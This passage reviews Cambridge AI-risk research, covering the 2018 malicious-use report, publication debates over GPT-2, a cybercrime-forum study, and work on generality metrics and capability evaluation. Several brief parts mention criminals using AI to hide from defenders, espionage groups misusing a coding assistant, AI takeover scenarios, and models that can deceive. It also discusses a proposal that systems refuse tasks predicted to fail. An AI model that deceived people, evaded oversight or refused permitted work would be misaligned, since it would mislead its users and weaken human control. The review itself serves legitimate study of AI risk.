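*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that these properties would lead to three changes unless defences kept up. The first was that existing threats would expand. If AI makes an attack cheaper, more people can afford it, and if the system also scales, each of them can attack more often and pick victims who were previously not worth the effort. People might also be more willing to attack if they don't have to see their victims. The report noted that military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress.

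New threats would also appear. Some would arise because software can do things no person can, such as imitate a stranger's voice convincingly or choose a flight path for every drone in a swarm. Others would come from the defenders' own use of AI. If one server controls many robots, for example, a successful attack on it can make them all fail at once.

Lastly, the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. For example, an assassin who sends an autonomous weapon need not be near the scene.

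These properties explain why attackers would want AI, but most of them help defenders too. A spam filter, for example, is as efficient and scalable as a spammer's software. The properties therefore don't show which side gains more from AI. The report accepts this and does not claim to know which side eventually will.

### Scale and precision

The report's most useful idea is that attackers face a choice between reaching many people and persuading a few. In phishing, a fraudster poses as someone trustworthy to extract money or information. Crude phishers send everybody the same message and make money despite a tiny success rate. Spear phishers use details about the victim, which works better but takes skilled labour.

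Some invented figures show what happens when software takes over that labour. Suppose that a fraudster has £1,000 to spend.

| | Same message to everyone | Tailored by a person | Tailored by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each message | £0.001 | £50 | £0.50 |
| Messages for £1,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Success rate | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
| Victims | 20 | 2 | 100 |
| Cost per victim | £50 | £500 | £10 |

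Tailored fraud that costs £500 a victim is profitable only against people with a lot to lose, but at £10 a victim almost anyone is worth trying. The software in this example is half as persuasive as the person, but it is more cost-effective because each attempt costs a hundredth as much. Brundage had this possibility in mind when he warned, in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, of abilities that are "subhuman but nevertheless much more scalable than human labour".

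The table covers costs only until the victim responds. Suppose that collecting the money, hiding it and avoiding the police costs another £40 each time, whichever method the fraudster uses. The cost per victim is then £90, £540 and £50. Software is still the cheapest, but the crude method now costs less than twice as much, rather than five times as much. How much AI changes crime therefore depends on the parts of the business that it does not make cheaper, which the report barely discusses.

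### Digital, physical and political security

Brundage and colleagues applied their argument to three domains, and found that defence was easier in some than in others.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that AI would help attackers find flaws in software, choose victims, evade detection and handle routine tasks such as talking to ransomware victims. It found no publicly documented attack that used AI, but it described demonstrations by researchers with no malicious intent, including a system from the company ZeroFox that wrote tailored tweets with a high click rate. It also cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62 per cent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year. Defenders have an advantage in digital security because a large email provider can protect all its customers at once by improving one filter.

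Physical attacks can happen anywhere, and defences such as radar, nets and lasers are too expensive to put everywhere. Groups such as the Islamic State had already attacked with cheap human-controlled drones, and the authors feared that autonomy would let one person do the work of many. In one of their invented scenarios, a cleaning robot slips in among a ministry's identical machines and kills the finance minister. They expected physical attacks to outpace defences for some time. But a single company, DJI, made about 70 per cent of consumer drones, and they thought it would help that a regulator would have few manufacturers to deal with.

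Political security covers surveillance, persuasion and deception. Many authoritarian governments could collect data on most of their citizens but could not afford to make full use of it, and AI would cut the cost. In another scenario, police arrest a man who has complained about corruption online and bought smoke bombs for a protest, because a supposedly 99.9 per cent accurate system has flagged him. The report also anticipated realistic fake videos of politicians, and automated accounts that spread messages aimed at the people most likely to believe them. Convincing fakes would also make it easier for a guilty person to dismiss a genuine recording as a forgery.

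*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking, since engineers can repair a program but have no comparable way to make voters less credulous. It also predicted that big technology companies could protect their own customers, while small firms, poorer states and individuals would depend on whatever protection was built into the products they bought.

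### The recommendations

Participants at the workshop had worried that policymakers who do not understand the technology might write bad rules. Researchers, afraid of premature regulation or of giving their field a bad name, might then avoid the subject, leaving policymakers no better informed.

The report made four recommendations. The first was that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers and not impede research unless the benefits justify it. The second was that researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let possible misuse influence what they study, and contact the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application. The third was to borrow good practice from fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, and the fourth was to bring a wider range of people into the discussion.

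These are deliberately broad, because the authors wanted to identify areas for study rather than make detailed proposals that might turn out to be unworkable. They were most confident about red teaming, in which an organisation asks experts to attack its own systems to find their weaknesses. They were less sure about formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system behaves as its designers intend, because many at the workshop doubted that it could work for complex AI. Several of the authors took up related ideas in a 2020 report on how developers could back up their claims.

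The authors partly followed their own advice in preparing the report, since people who built AI systems at OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft attended the workshop. Within Cambridge, however, the collaboration they recommended was limited to one professor attending the workshop and giving advice.

### The dispute over openness

The proposals about publishing research met the most resistance. Machine learning researchers usually put their methods online, often with the code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a result. Researchers could assess the risks of a finding before publishing it, or share it only with organisations that met certain standards of security and ethics. A company could also let customers use a system over the internet while keeping the code private, so that it could forbid harmful uses and limit how fast anyone used the system.

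Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, told E-Commerce Times that the report's ideas could slow AI development by moving away from a successful model of innovation, and that fairly few people try to use AI for bad purposes. In Futurism's *Making AI More Secret Could Prevent Us From Making It Better*, a science writer objected that restrictions would not keep AI from attackers. She added that companies already hid too much and that outsiders needed to see algorithms to find bias and security flaws.

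The report answers some of this criticism. It accepts that determined, well-funded attackers could steal code, and its proposals are meant mainly to hinder less capable ones. It stresses the benefits of openness and says that anyone who withholds research should give public reasons, so that safety does not become an excuse for commercial secrecy. Castro's point about numbers is weaker than it looks, because a few attackers can do a lot of harm if their tools scale. His worry about slower progress is more serious, and the report does not estimate how much progress would be lost to weigh against the benefit.

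The question became practical in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write believable paragraphs, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing it once the maker has had time to fix it.

EFF criticised the comparison because, with machine-written fake news, there is no software maker to warn and no repair to wait for, and OpenAI had set no date for full release. It argued that silence would not reduce the danger, since powerful institutions would soon reproduce the work while the public stayed ignorant of it. EFF wanted at least academics to have the full model. That March, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner at which guests acted as a company's review panel and considered whether to publish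 an imaginary breakthrough, as described in the Partnership's *When is it appropriate to publish high stakes AI research*.

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019), by Jess Whittlestone of CFI and Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project, argued that disagreements that seem to be about the value of openness are often about facts. One person may fear misuse most, while another fears that secrecy will concentrate power in a few rich laboratories. They may also differ over whether withholding a result achieves anything when a rival will soon publish it, and over how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who expects them soon has reason to practise withholding results now, even if today's models are harmless.

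Whittlestone and Ovadya also showed that researchers decide what to release, when, and to whom, rather than just choosing between open and closed. Most already withhold something that another group would need to run their system. They called for institutions to make such decisions legitimately, so that a laboratory could not cite the risk of misuse whenever it wanted to keep an advance to itself.

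The fullest analysis came from Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Allan Dafoe had co-written the 2018 report, but this paper complicates the report's advice to learn from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers might well find the flaw anyway, and programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes it completely and reaches everyone through an automatic update. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that AI research shares these features. Physical attacks by drone, for example, had no cheap and effective remedy, so a publication that helps both sides may help the attacker more.

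EFF and the Oxford researchers Shevlane and Dafoe therefore agreed that the comparison with software flaws fails because there is no repair. EFF concluded that waiting achieved nothing, while Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that publishing had less defensive value than its supporters claimed. Which of them is right in a given case depends largely on the attackers. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it, and withholding can work only against them. Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway, and asked researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow.

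### How the forecasts have held up

Other critics complained that nobody could tell how likely the scenarios were. In *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018), the analyst Jon Collins wrote that risk is the product of probability and impact, but that the report offered little on probability beyond the word "plausible". Peter Eckersley of EFF, who co-wrote the report, told E-Commerce Times that people have to start early when a technology may change a great deal and the precautions take years. Collins's objection stands, because Eckersley's argument justifies preparing in general but does not help anyone choose between preparing for fraud and preparing for robot assassins.

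The report gives no probabilities, which also makes its forecasts hard to score. The University's announcement was bolder than the report, forecasting rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse over the next decade and an unprecedented rise in the use of bots. By contrast, Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company High-Tech Bridge, said in Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future* that he saw no substantial AI-driven risk in the digital domain for at least five years. In his view, criminals could not afford the long investment that AI required and succeeded because organisations neglected basic security.

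The closest test so far comes from Cambridge's own Department of Computer Science and Technology. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines how people in the cybercrime underground had taken up generative AI, using a collection of more than 100 million posts from its forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. Jack Hughes works at the department's Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, and the other two have their main posts at Edinburgh and Strathclyde.

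Hughes and colleagues imagined two futures as upper and lower limits. In the "stand-alone complex", AI agents package a whole criminal business so that one person can run it. In "vibercrime", chatbots that write code let more beginners in, but criminals make money in much the same way as before. The researchers found less change than even vibercrime would involve.

The evidence from the forums counts against the prediction that AI would widen the set of people able to attack. Beginners got little use from coding assistants because they could already take ready-made scripts from other criminals. Those who benefited were mostly skilled already and used AI for routine programming. Hughes and colleagues also argued that coding is a fairly marginal skill in this trade. The harder problems are administration, managing customers and turning stolen goods into money, as with the £40 in the earlier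 example.

The prediction about scale has proved more accurate. AI made the most difference in activities that criminals had already largely automated, such as manipulating search rankings, running social media bots and some romance scams. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* adds that criminals had most success using AI to hide the patterns that defenders look for, a use the 2018 report also predicted.

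Kolochenko's view of AI as an aid to existing crime fits the forum evidence well, but his argument about cost does not. The criminals did not have to invest in AI because technology companies built it, and most of the users in the study turned to mainstream products.

That last finding is also relevant to the dispute over openness. Hughes and colleagues saw encouraging signs that the safeguards in commercial models were limiting new kinds of harm. A company can maintain such safeguards more easily when customers use the model through its servers, as the 2018 report described. It is easier to remove the protections from models that anyone can download.

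But forum posts are a partial record. The study left out states and serious organised crime, which have more money and skill, and successful fraudsters have little reason to explain their methods in public. Hughes and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that cyber-espionage groups had used its coding assistant to run common hacking tools at greater scale, and a rebuttal that pointed to a high failure rate. They also mention a study that found more abusive internet addresses and cryptocurrency scam reports after ChatGPT's release than before, though this doesn't establish what caused the increase. Hughes and colleagues published their own study in March 2026, so it doesn't cover what criminals have done with the stronger models released since.

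The paper's three authors, none of them from CSER or CFI, dismiss scenarios in which an AI system escapes and seizes control of infrastructure as "effectively science fiction". Posts by criminals cannot settle whether such scenarios are realistic, but the remark shows how far some of the department's security researchers were from sharing the concerns that led to CSER's founding.

The political forecasts are harder to judge. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2018 that recording and authentication technology was still ahead of forgery, but they expected it to lose that lead. While they were drafting the report, face-swapped pornographic videos, the first "deepfakes", spread online, and Reddit and other websites cracked down on them. Brundage and colleagues took the crackdown as evidence that platforms could slow the spread of such tools. In early 2026, as Hughes and colleagues recount, people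 used the image generator Grok to make sexualised and violent pictures of real people without their consent. This took no special skill, and Grok was part of X, the social media platform where they could post the results.

The Grok case bears out the prediction that convincing fakes of real people would become easy to make. It also weakens Brundage and colleagues' hope that platforms would act as a check, because the platform's own tool produced the images. But since the harm was sexual abuse rather than electoral fraud, the case does not test the report's larger political claims, that fakes would sway voters and lead people to distrust genuine recordings. Brundage and colleagues were cautious about the effect on voters, writing that political bots clearly helped to spread false news but that it was unclear how far they succeeded in shaping opinion.

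## Measuring what AI systems can do: technical work inside the centres, from 2017

Cambridge's engineers played almost no part in the malicious use report, but the centres did some technical research of their own on how to measure what AI systems can do and predict when they will fail. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València who was also affiliated with CFI, led most of this research. He worked mainly with psychologists, colleagues from Valencia and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, and only occasionally with anyone from Cambridge's technical departments.

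### A visitor from Valencia

Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds* came out in 2017. That April, in *Warning intelligence not included* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017), he asked whether anyone had accurate instruments for comparing people, AI systems and groups made up of both. He thought the question urgent for safety, and argued that governance needs measurement as much as science and engineering do. By March 2018 he was visiting CFI, according to the title page of *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), a set of notes with an early version of his measure of generality.

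The work belonged to CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme, which compares human, animal and artificial minds. An early paper, "Mapping Intelligence: Requirements and Possibilities", argued for a single atlas of all three. CSER lists 16 authors, including Huw Price, Stephen Cave, the psychologist Lucy Cheke and the philosopher of science Marta Halina. Only Adrian Weller, in Engineering, held a post in a Cambridge technical department, so the paper counts as joint work but is weak evidence that Engineering had taken up the subject.

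Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh also led a project on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a very wide range of tasks. The Future of Life Institute funded it through an AI safety grants competition. Safety researchers usually study one danger, such as a system that resists interruption, in one type of AI, such as programs that learn by trial and error. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues pointed out in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* that nobody had surveyed the characteristics that matter for safety across the different types. CSER's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* describes the project's aim as mapping AGI's risks from the standpoint of generality. One of the project's questions was which kinds of general automation would be both safe and efficient.

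The two men continued to co-author papers, and at least twelve of the publications on CSER's list name them both. Weller and Hernández-Orallo appear together on only one, the mapping paper. The centres' strongest technical partnership was therefore between Cambridge and Valencia.

### Capability and generality

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure of generality designed to apply to a single person, animal or machine without reference to how others had done. The usual statistics of general intelligence describe only a population. The new measure distinguishes, for example, between two students who both score 60 per cent in an exam, one by answering all the easy questions and the other by getting easy and hard ones right in equal proportion. A teacher can guess only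 how the first student will do on a new question.

They begin with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the difficulty of a task, h, and the vertical axis shows the share of tasks of that difficulty that the system solves, ψ(h). Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

This integral and the next run from zero to infinity. To find generality, they first weight each success by its difficulty, then divide by capability to get the average difficulty of the tasks the system solved, H:

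M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh  and  H = M / Ψ

Suppose that a system solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it. The average difficulty of its successes is then exactly half its capability, so 2H − Ψ is zero. If it misses some easy tasks and solves some harder ones instead, H rises. The "spread", S, measures how far the system departs from the perfect step, and generality, Γ, is its reciprocal:

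S = √((2H − Ψ)Ψ) = √(2M − Ψ²)  and  Γ = 1 / S

In a hypothetical example, system A solves every task up to difficulty 4, half of those between 4 and 6, and none above 6. System B solves half of the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10, and none above 10.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, Ψ | 4 + 1 = 5 | 10 × ½ = 5 |
| Weighted successes, M | 8 + 5 = 13 | 25 |
| Average difficulty solved, H | 2.6 | 5 |
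| Spread, S | √(26 − 25) = 1 | √(50 − 25) = 5 |
| Generality, Γ | 1 | 0.2 |

The systems are equally capable, but A is five times as general. B can do some tasks that A cannot, for example at difficulty 9, but it fails half of the simplest tasks. A user who knows how hard a task is can predict A's result well, except at difficulties between 4 and 6, while B has an even chance of success at every difficulty up to 10. A perfectly general system that solves one task also solves every easier one.

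Because Γ depends on the units of difficulty, the paper also gives a normalised version that runs from −1 to +1. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, A scores 0.98 and B scores 0. A system that failed every task below 5 and solved every task above it would score −1.

### What the measure found, and what it depends on

The five authors listed six affiliations: Valencia, CFI, CSER, the European Commission's research centre, Cambridge's Department of Psychology and its Psychometrics Centre, which specialises in mental testing. None came from a technical department. The data covered people, orangutans, rats, chess programs and video game players.

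The difference between capability and generality was clearest in a test that involved continuing a series of letters. Two programs built to find arithmetic progressions scored between 11 and 12 for capability, which is very good, but were less general than most of the 48 people who took the test. The programs solved difficult series based on arithmetic progressions but failed simple ones based on other patterns, which an average score would not have shown.

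By this measure, ten rats showed low generality in a memory test that used up to 72 smells and required them to tell a new smell from those they had already met. This casts doubt on the standard assumption that a rat performs perfectly up to some limit and then fails. The rats' performance declined slightly, starting well before any such limit and continuing well after it.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also revisited the psychologist Charles Spearman's hypothesis that general ability is less evident among the more able. In their terms, this means that generality should fall as capability rises. Only one of their 13 analyses showed a notable fall, with a correlation of −0.32. The largest correlation, 0.92, was in the opposite direction and came from a test of recognising distorted pictures, but they suspected that the experiment's design had produced it.

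The exception shows the method's main weakness, which is that the judgement of which system is more general depends on how researchers define difficulty. The exception came from 419 programs that sorted iris flowers into three species. A flower counted as difficult if its nearest neighbours in the data belonged to other species. When the researchers instead measured difficulty by the number of questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower, the correlation changed to +0.11, and the most capable program changed from a neural network to a much simpler linear method.

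The paper acknowledges that the choice matters a great deal, and proposes deriving difficulty from the task itself wherever possible. Some of its evidence supports this. A purely computational measure of the letter series' complexity predicted fairly well which ones people would find hard. The paper expresses hope that a universal measure might follow, but does not provide one.

The name also suggests a broader ability than the formula measures. By the formula, a program that solves every easy maze and no hard ones is highly general at mazes, even if it can do nothing else. Most of the work in supporting a claim about AGI would be choosing a broad enough set of tasks and putting them all on one scale of difficulty.

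### Does more control mean less risk?

*Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) applied an early form of these ideas to safety. John Burden, then at the University of York, later moved to CFI, and in 2023 he co-wrote a paper on agentic systems with members of Engineering's alignment group.

They thought that risk generally rises with capability, because people cannot fully foresee what a more capable system will do. Generality makes a system harder to vouch for, but it also reassures users that an assistant will manage every easy task.

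To these factors they added control, by which they meant how reliable and deliberate a system's actions are. Their example is a grid of squares that an agent, the program under test, must cross to reach a goal within a fixed number of steps. Some squares are pits, and an agent that enters one stays there. The difficulty of a grid is one minus the chance that an agent wandering at random would succeed, and the risk is the chance of falling into a pit. The agent's control in a grid μ is

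c = Hmax − H(μ)

where H(μ) is now the entropy of the squares it is likely to visit, a measure of how unpredictable its route is, and Hmax is the largest possible value. They average c over the grids in which the agent has a high enough chance of success.

They inferred that more control means less risk. Entropy falls as control rises, so in grids where the agent normally succeeds, it strays less from the successful path and is less likely to end up in a pit.

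The definition of control limits how much this establishes. If a grid counts towards control only when the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time, the risk in those grids can be at most 10 per cent, because every fall is a failure. An agent that walked straight to the goal in half of all grids and straight into a pit in the other half would have high control and a 50 per cent risk overall. The inference therefore covers only tasks the agent can already do, which are unlikely to include the most dangerous cases.

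Burden and Hernández-Orallo also cautioned that deliberate action is safer only if the system's goals are acceptable, and that a system with too much control over its surroundings may restrict everyone else. They offered the grid as an illustration and reported no experiments with it, so the relation between control and risk was still a conjecture.

### The Animal-AI Olympics

The centres' best-known experiment used methods from the study of animal minds. By 2019, AI had beaten people at chess, Go and many video games, but programs were usually tested on the same game they had trained on. Researchers who study animal minds instead give an animal a problem it has not met before, and rule out ways of solving it that don't use the ability being tested. In *The Animal AI Olympics*, Crosby, Beyret and Halina argued that animal-level intelligence was a natural step towards human-level intelligence.

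Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) built a simulated arena for such tests, described in *The Animal-AI Environment*. The agent is a sphere that can roll forwards and backwards and turn. It sees through one camera and looks for food, which is green and gold balls, among walls, ramps, boxes and transparent tubes. Experimenters can switch off the lights to test whether the agent remembers where things were.

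All six authors gave CFI as an address, but they also held other posts. Benjamin Beyret, Matthew Crosby and Murray Shanahan, who supplied much of the machine learning, were at Imperial College London, one of CFI's partner sites. Cheke and Halina were at Cambridge, and the sixth author was at Valencia.

They first showed why the tests had to be secret. One agent trained on a single type of maze, and another only among randomly placed walls.

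| Maze in the test | Trained on 2 × 2 mazes | Trained on random walls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 99% | 64% |
| 3 × 3 | 78% | 70% |
| Scrambled | 55% | 53% |
| Circular | 41% | 39% |

The first agent's lead fell from 35 percentage points to two when the maze no longer resembled those in its training, because most of what it had learned was how to solve 2 × 2 mazes.

The organisers wrote 300 tests for the competition, 30 for each of ten skills, from finding food to understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. Entrants could train their agents however they liked. According to GoodAI's *Animal AI Olympics results*, they knew only the names and short descriptions of the categories, and saw only their score in each while the contest ran. The competition drew more than 60 entries. An agent called Trrrrr won, and Ironbar came second.

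At the half-way point the best agents scored about 40 per cent, while people scored close to 100. Nematode worms could pass some of the easier tests, but only animals such as crows and chimpanzees could pass some of the hardest. The agents did best on tests of navigation and choosing between rewards, which resemble ordinary training problems, and worst on tests that required them to plan or keep track of things they could not see. The organisers' page, *Animal AI Olympics*, compares 36 tests with an experiment in which dingoes had to go round a barrier. The winner passed 12 of them, and the ten leading teams averaged 12 per cent.

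Children aged six to ten later did significantly better than the top entries. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), which describes a successor environment whose agent has a jointed body, calls the competition's results disappointing and says the best agents matched children in only three categories: food retrieval, remembering a layout in the dark, and numerosity, or choosing between quantities. The match in numerosity is less impressive because children also found those tests hard, as they did the tests on causal reasoning and hidden objects, according to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), an account of the project.

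The scores do not show which learning method is best. Each entrant chose both an algorithm and how to train it, so either could explain a better result, as Beyret and colleagues acknowledged. They recommended comparing each algorithm and its training together, and looking at results across many skills, because an agent may pass a few tests by luck. The comparison with children has a similar problem, since a six-year-old has had years of practice with real objects.

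The test has nevertheless stayed in use longer than the methods it was designed for. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) tested language models on the same 40 tasks that the children had taken, so researchers could compare the models directly with the children and the 2019 entrants. All of these scores predate the current generation of models, so they cannot show what is difficult for AI now.

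### Knowing in advance

By 2023 the group had moved from measuring abilities to predicting failures. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as how far people can anticipate the outcomes they care about, such as performance and safety. It argues that when a delivery robot loses a parcel, whether somebody could have foreseen the failure matters more than whether somebody can explain it afterwards. Weller's research on transparency had concentrated on such explanations.

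The paper's main example compares six self-driving systems, each with an average success rate of 62.5 per cent. The first does worse as the road becomes more winding, and the second as the fog thickens, so a passenger can check the map or the weather before deciding whether to travel. Any pattern in the failures of the fifth and sixth is too complicated for a simple rule. The paper recommends adding a second system that predicts whether the first will succeed and rejects the task if the risk is too high.

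They say both that the more predictable system is preferable, other things being equal, and that predictability should take priority over performance. The cars support only the first claim, because all six perform equally well. A seventh car might complete 900 trips out of 1,000 and fail unpredictably on the other 100. With a perfect forecast, the first car completes 625 trips, refuses 375 and never fails. The first car is the better choice if a failure means a crash, but probably not if it means arriving late. The case for predictability is therefore strongest where failure does serious harm and refusal does little, but refusal may also seriously harm a patient who needs an urgent diagnosis.

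The paper has 15 authors, most of them from Valencia and the centres. Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology is second on the list of affiliations. Such lists normally follow the order of the authors, so the department is probably one of the affiliations of the first author, Lexin Zhou. If so, this was joint work, and a rare case in which the technical partner came from Computer Science rather than Engineering.

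### General scales

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in April 2026, presented a method for making such predictions. It responded to a problem with benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare their models. If a model gets 80 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, one can't tell from the score whether it will answer a particular question in it correctly, and the score is an even poorer guide to how it will do on questions from elsewhere.

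They wrote 18 scales, most of them for mental abilities or areas of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, attention and natural science. A few cover other things that make a question hard, such as its length. A guide explains how to rate a question from 0 to 5 or more on each scale. The language model GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings.

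The ratings showed that benchmarks often measure something other than what their makers say. Zhou and colleagues required a benchmark to place a good range of demands on the ability it is meant to test and only low demands on any other. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. For instance, the questions in a civil service examination presented as a test of logical reasoning varied more in how much applied and social science they required than in how much logical reasoning.

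They then gave the questions to 15 language models and drew a curve for each model on each scale, much as in the 2021 paper. To measure a model's success at level 3 of logical reasoning, they used only questions that demanded no more than level 3 on every other scale, so that failures caused by not knowing chemistry, for example, would not be counted as failures of logic. A model's ability on a scale is the area under its smoothed curve. An ability of 4 means the model has an even chance of correctly answering questions at level 4.

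These profiles help to settle an argument about whether language models can reason, because the two sides were often describing different levels of difficulty. One mid-sized model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Of two benchmarks meant to test mathematical reasoning, it scored 90.5 per cent on one whose typical question demands 2 and 1 on those scales, and 13.3 per cent on one where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5.

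Predicting whether a model would answer a particular question correctly was a harder test. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, a good predictor should assign the first a higher chance of success, which guessing would do half the time. A simple program that saw only the ratings did so about 84 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of question, 81 per cent on new tasks and 75 per cent on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did about as well on familiar kinds of question, but fell to 79 per cent on new tasks and lost more on new benchmarks. Ratings that people can read were therefore more useful for new tasks and benchmarks than a larger system that nobody can interpret, although 75 per cent is still far from a guarantee of safety.

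One objection is that a language model, GPT-4o, did the rating. In a check against five people, its ratings closely matched the ones they agreed on, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is full agreement. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its performance was the easiest to predict. Its role as rater cannot fully explain this, because it was also the easiest for the two predictors that never saw the ratings.

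A bigger problem is that the questions become too easy as models improve. The best model in the study, OpenAI's o1, already answered 84 per cent of them correctly, and the set contains very few good questions above level 5. The scales have no upper limit, but somebody has to write questions hard enough for the models of late 2026. Zhou and colleagues expected to extend the scales, and others have begun to use them. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the ratings to choose a small set of questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark at less cost.

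For safety, what a system tends to do matters as well as what it can do. A model may be able to deceive but seldom try. The published scales do not yet cover such propensities. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the co-authors called extending the scales to them particularly exciting, because it could help test whether a model's behaviour matches human intentions and whether people can keep it under control.

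The paper is joint work that did not depend on Weller. Seven of its 26 authors list CFI, and only Katherine Collins lists Engineering. The other Cambridge authors came from Psychology, Linguistics and the Psychometrics Centre, and seven authors list Valencia. Publicity again divided the credit differently. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) said that Cambridge had led the study, while Microsoft's *ADeLe* presented it as work by Microsoft researchers with Princeton and Valencia.

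### Agents that do data science

CFI's next project tests agents that complete whole tasks, rather than models that answer single questions. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge in America data science benchmark* records a gift of $517,693 over two years for a benchmark of how well language model agents do data science, which means drawing conclusions from data to inform decisions. The American funder awarded it under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, after a call for tests of agents on consequential real-world tasks. Lorenzo Pacchiardi of CFI leads the project with Hernández-Orallo and Cheke.

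In *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi surveyed the existing tools for evaluating AI both as an assistant to a data scientist and as an agent. All three gave CFI as their affiliation, and Hernández-Orallo also gave Valencia. The benchmark that was to follow does not appear to have come out yet. Data science is close to the daily work of Cambridge's machine learning groups, but none of the three, nor any of the project's three leaders, lists a post in Engineering or Computer Science.

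## Reports on verifying developers' claims and on computing power, 2019–2024

Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER worked on how outsiders can check what a company says about its AI systems. A 2019 study found that more than 80 organisations had published principles for ethical AI. These principles were not binding, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a developer followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) contrasted this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, technologies and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than because its maker advertises a concern for safety.

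### The workshop and the authors

The report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019 with 35 participants from universities, AI companies and civil society groups. Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh attended from Cambridge, but Belfield and Adrian Weller did not. Afterwards, some participants wrote the report with new authors who filled gaps in their expertise. Specialists drafted the parts on their own subjects. As reviewers sent comments, the authors narrowed the topic from trust in general to verifiable claims.

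The report has 59 authors, five of whom led the work equally. Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger were at OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang was at McGill University and Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal. The other two, Avin and Belfield, listed both CSER and CFI as their affiliations. Weller is 46th in an author list ordered roughly by size of contribution, and his listed affiliations are the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, not CFI.

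Most of the technical specialists worked outside Cambridge. They included machine learning researchers at Mila, six authors from Oxford, four from Google Research, one from the chip maker Intel and one from Adelard, a company that assesses the safety of engineered systems. David Krueger, who later moved to Cambridge's Engineering department, was still in Montreal. The report does not credit its sections to individuals, so readers can only guess at Weller's part in the pages on interpretability, his own subject.

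### What counts as a verifiable claim

Brundage and colleagues defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true. The evidence need not be mathematical proof. For example, a promise to follow stated rules on data use can be tested if somebody can see the records, whereas a promise to act in society's interests is too vague to test.

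They took this approach from safety engineering. To show that a nuclear power station is safe, for example, its operator must divide that claim into narrower ones, give evidence for each, and explain how the evidence supports the conclusion, so that a regulator can challenge any step.

The report recommends ten mechanisms for producing such evidence. The institutional ones affect people's incentives, the software ones reveal how a particular system works, and the hardware ones concern the computers it runs on.

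| Type | Mechanism | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party auditing | A task force should study how to conduct and fund audits |
| Institutional | Red teaming | Developers should attack their own systems and share their methods |
| Institutional | Bias and safety bounties | Developers should try paying outsiders who find faults |
| Institutional | Incident sharing | Developers should tell others more about failures |
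| Software | Audit trails | Standards bodies should set rules for logs of safety-critical systems |
| Software | Interpretability | Developers and funders should support research that helps auditors |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers should share tools and test them against common standards |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and academia should build security features into AI chips |
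| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | At least one laboratory should account in detail for one project |
| Hardware | Computing power for academics | Governments should pay for much more of it |

The last two also help outsiders check claims. An auditor who finds that a company had far more computing power than it reported using can ask what the rest was for. Academics need large computers to rebuild or thoroughly test a large model, and without them they often have to rely on the developer's claims.

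### One privacy claim and its checks

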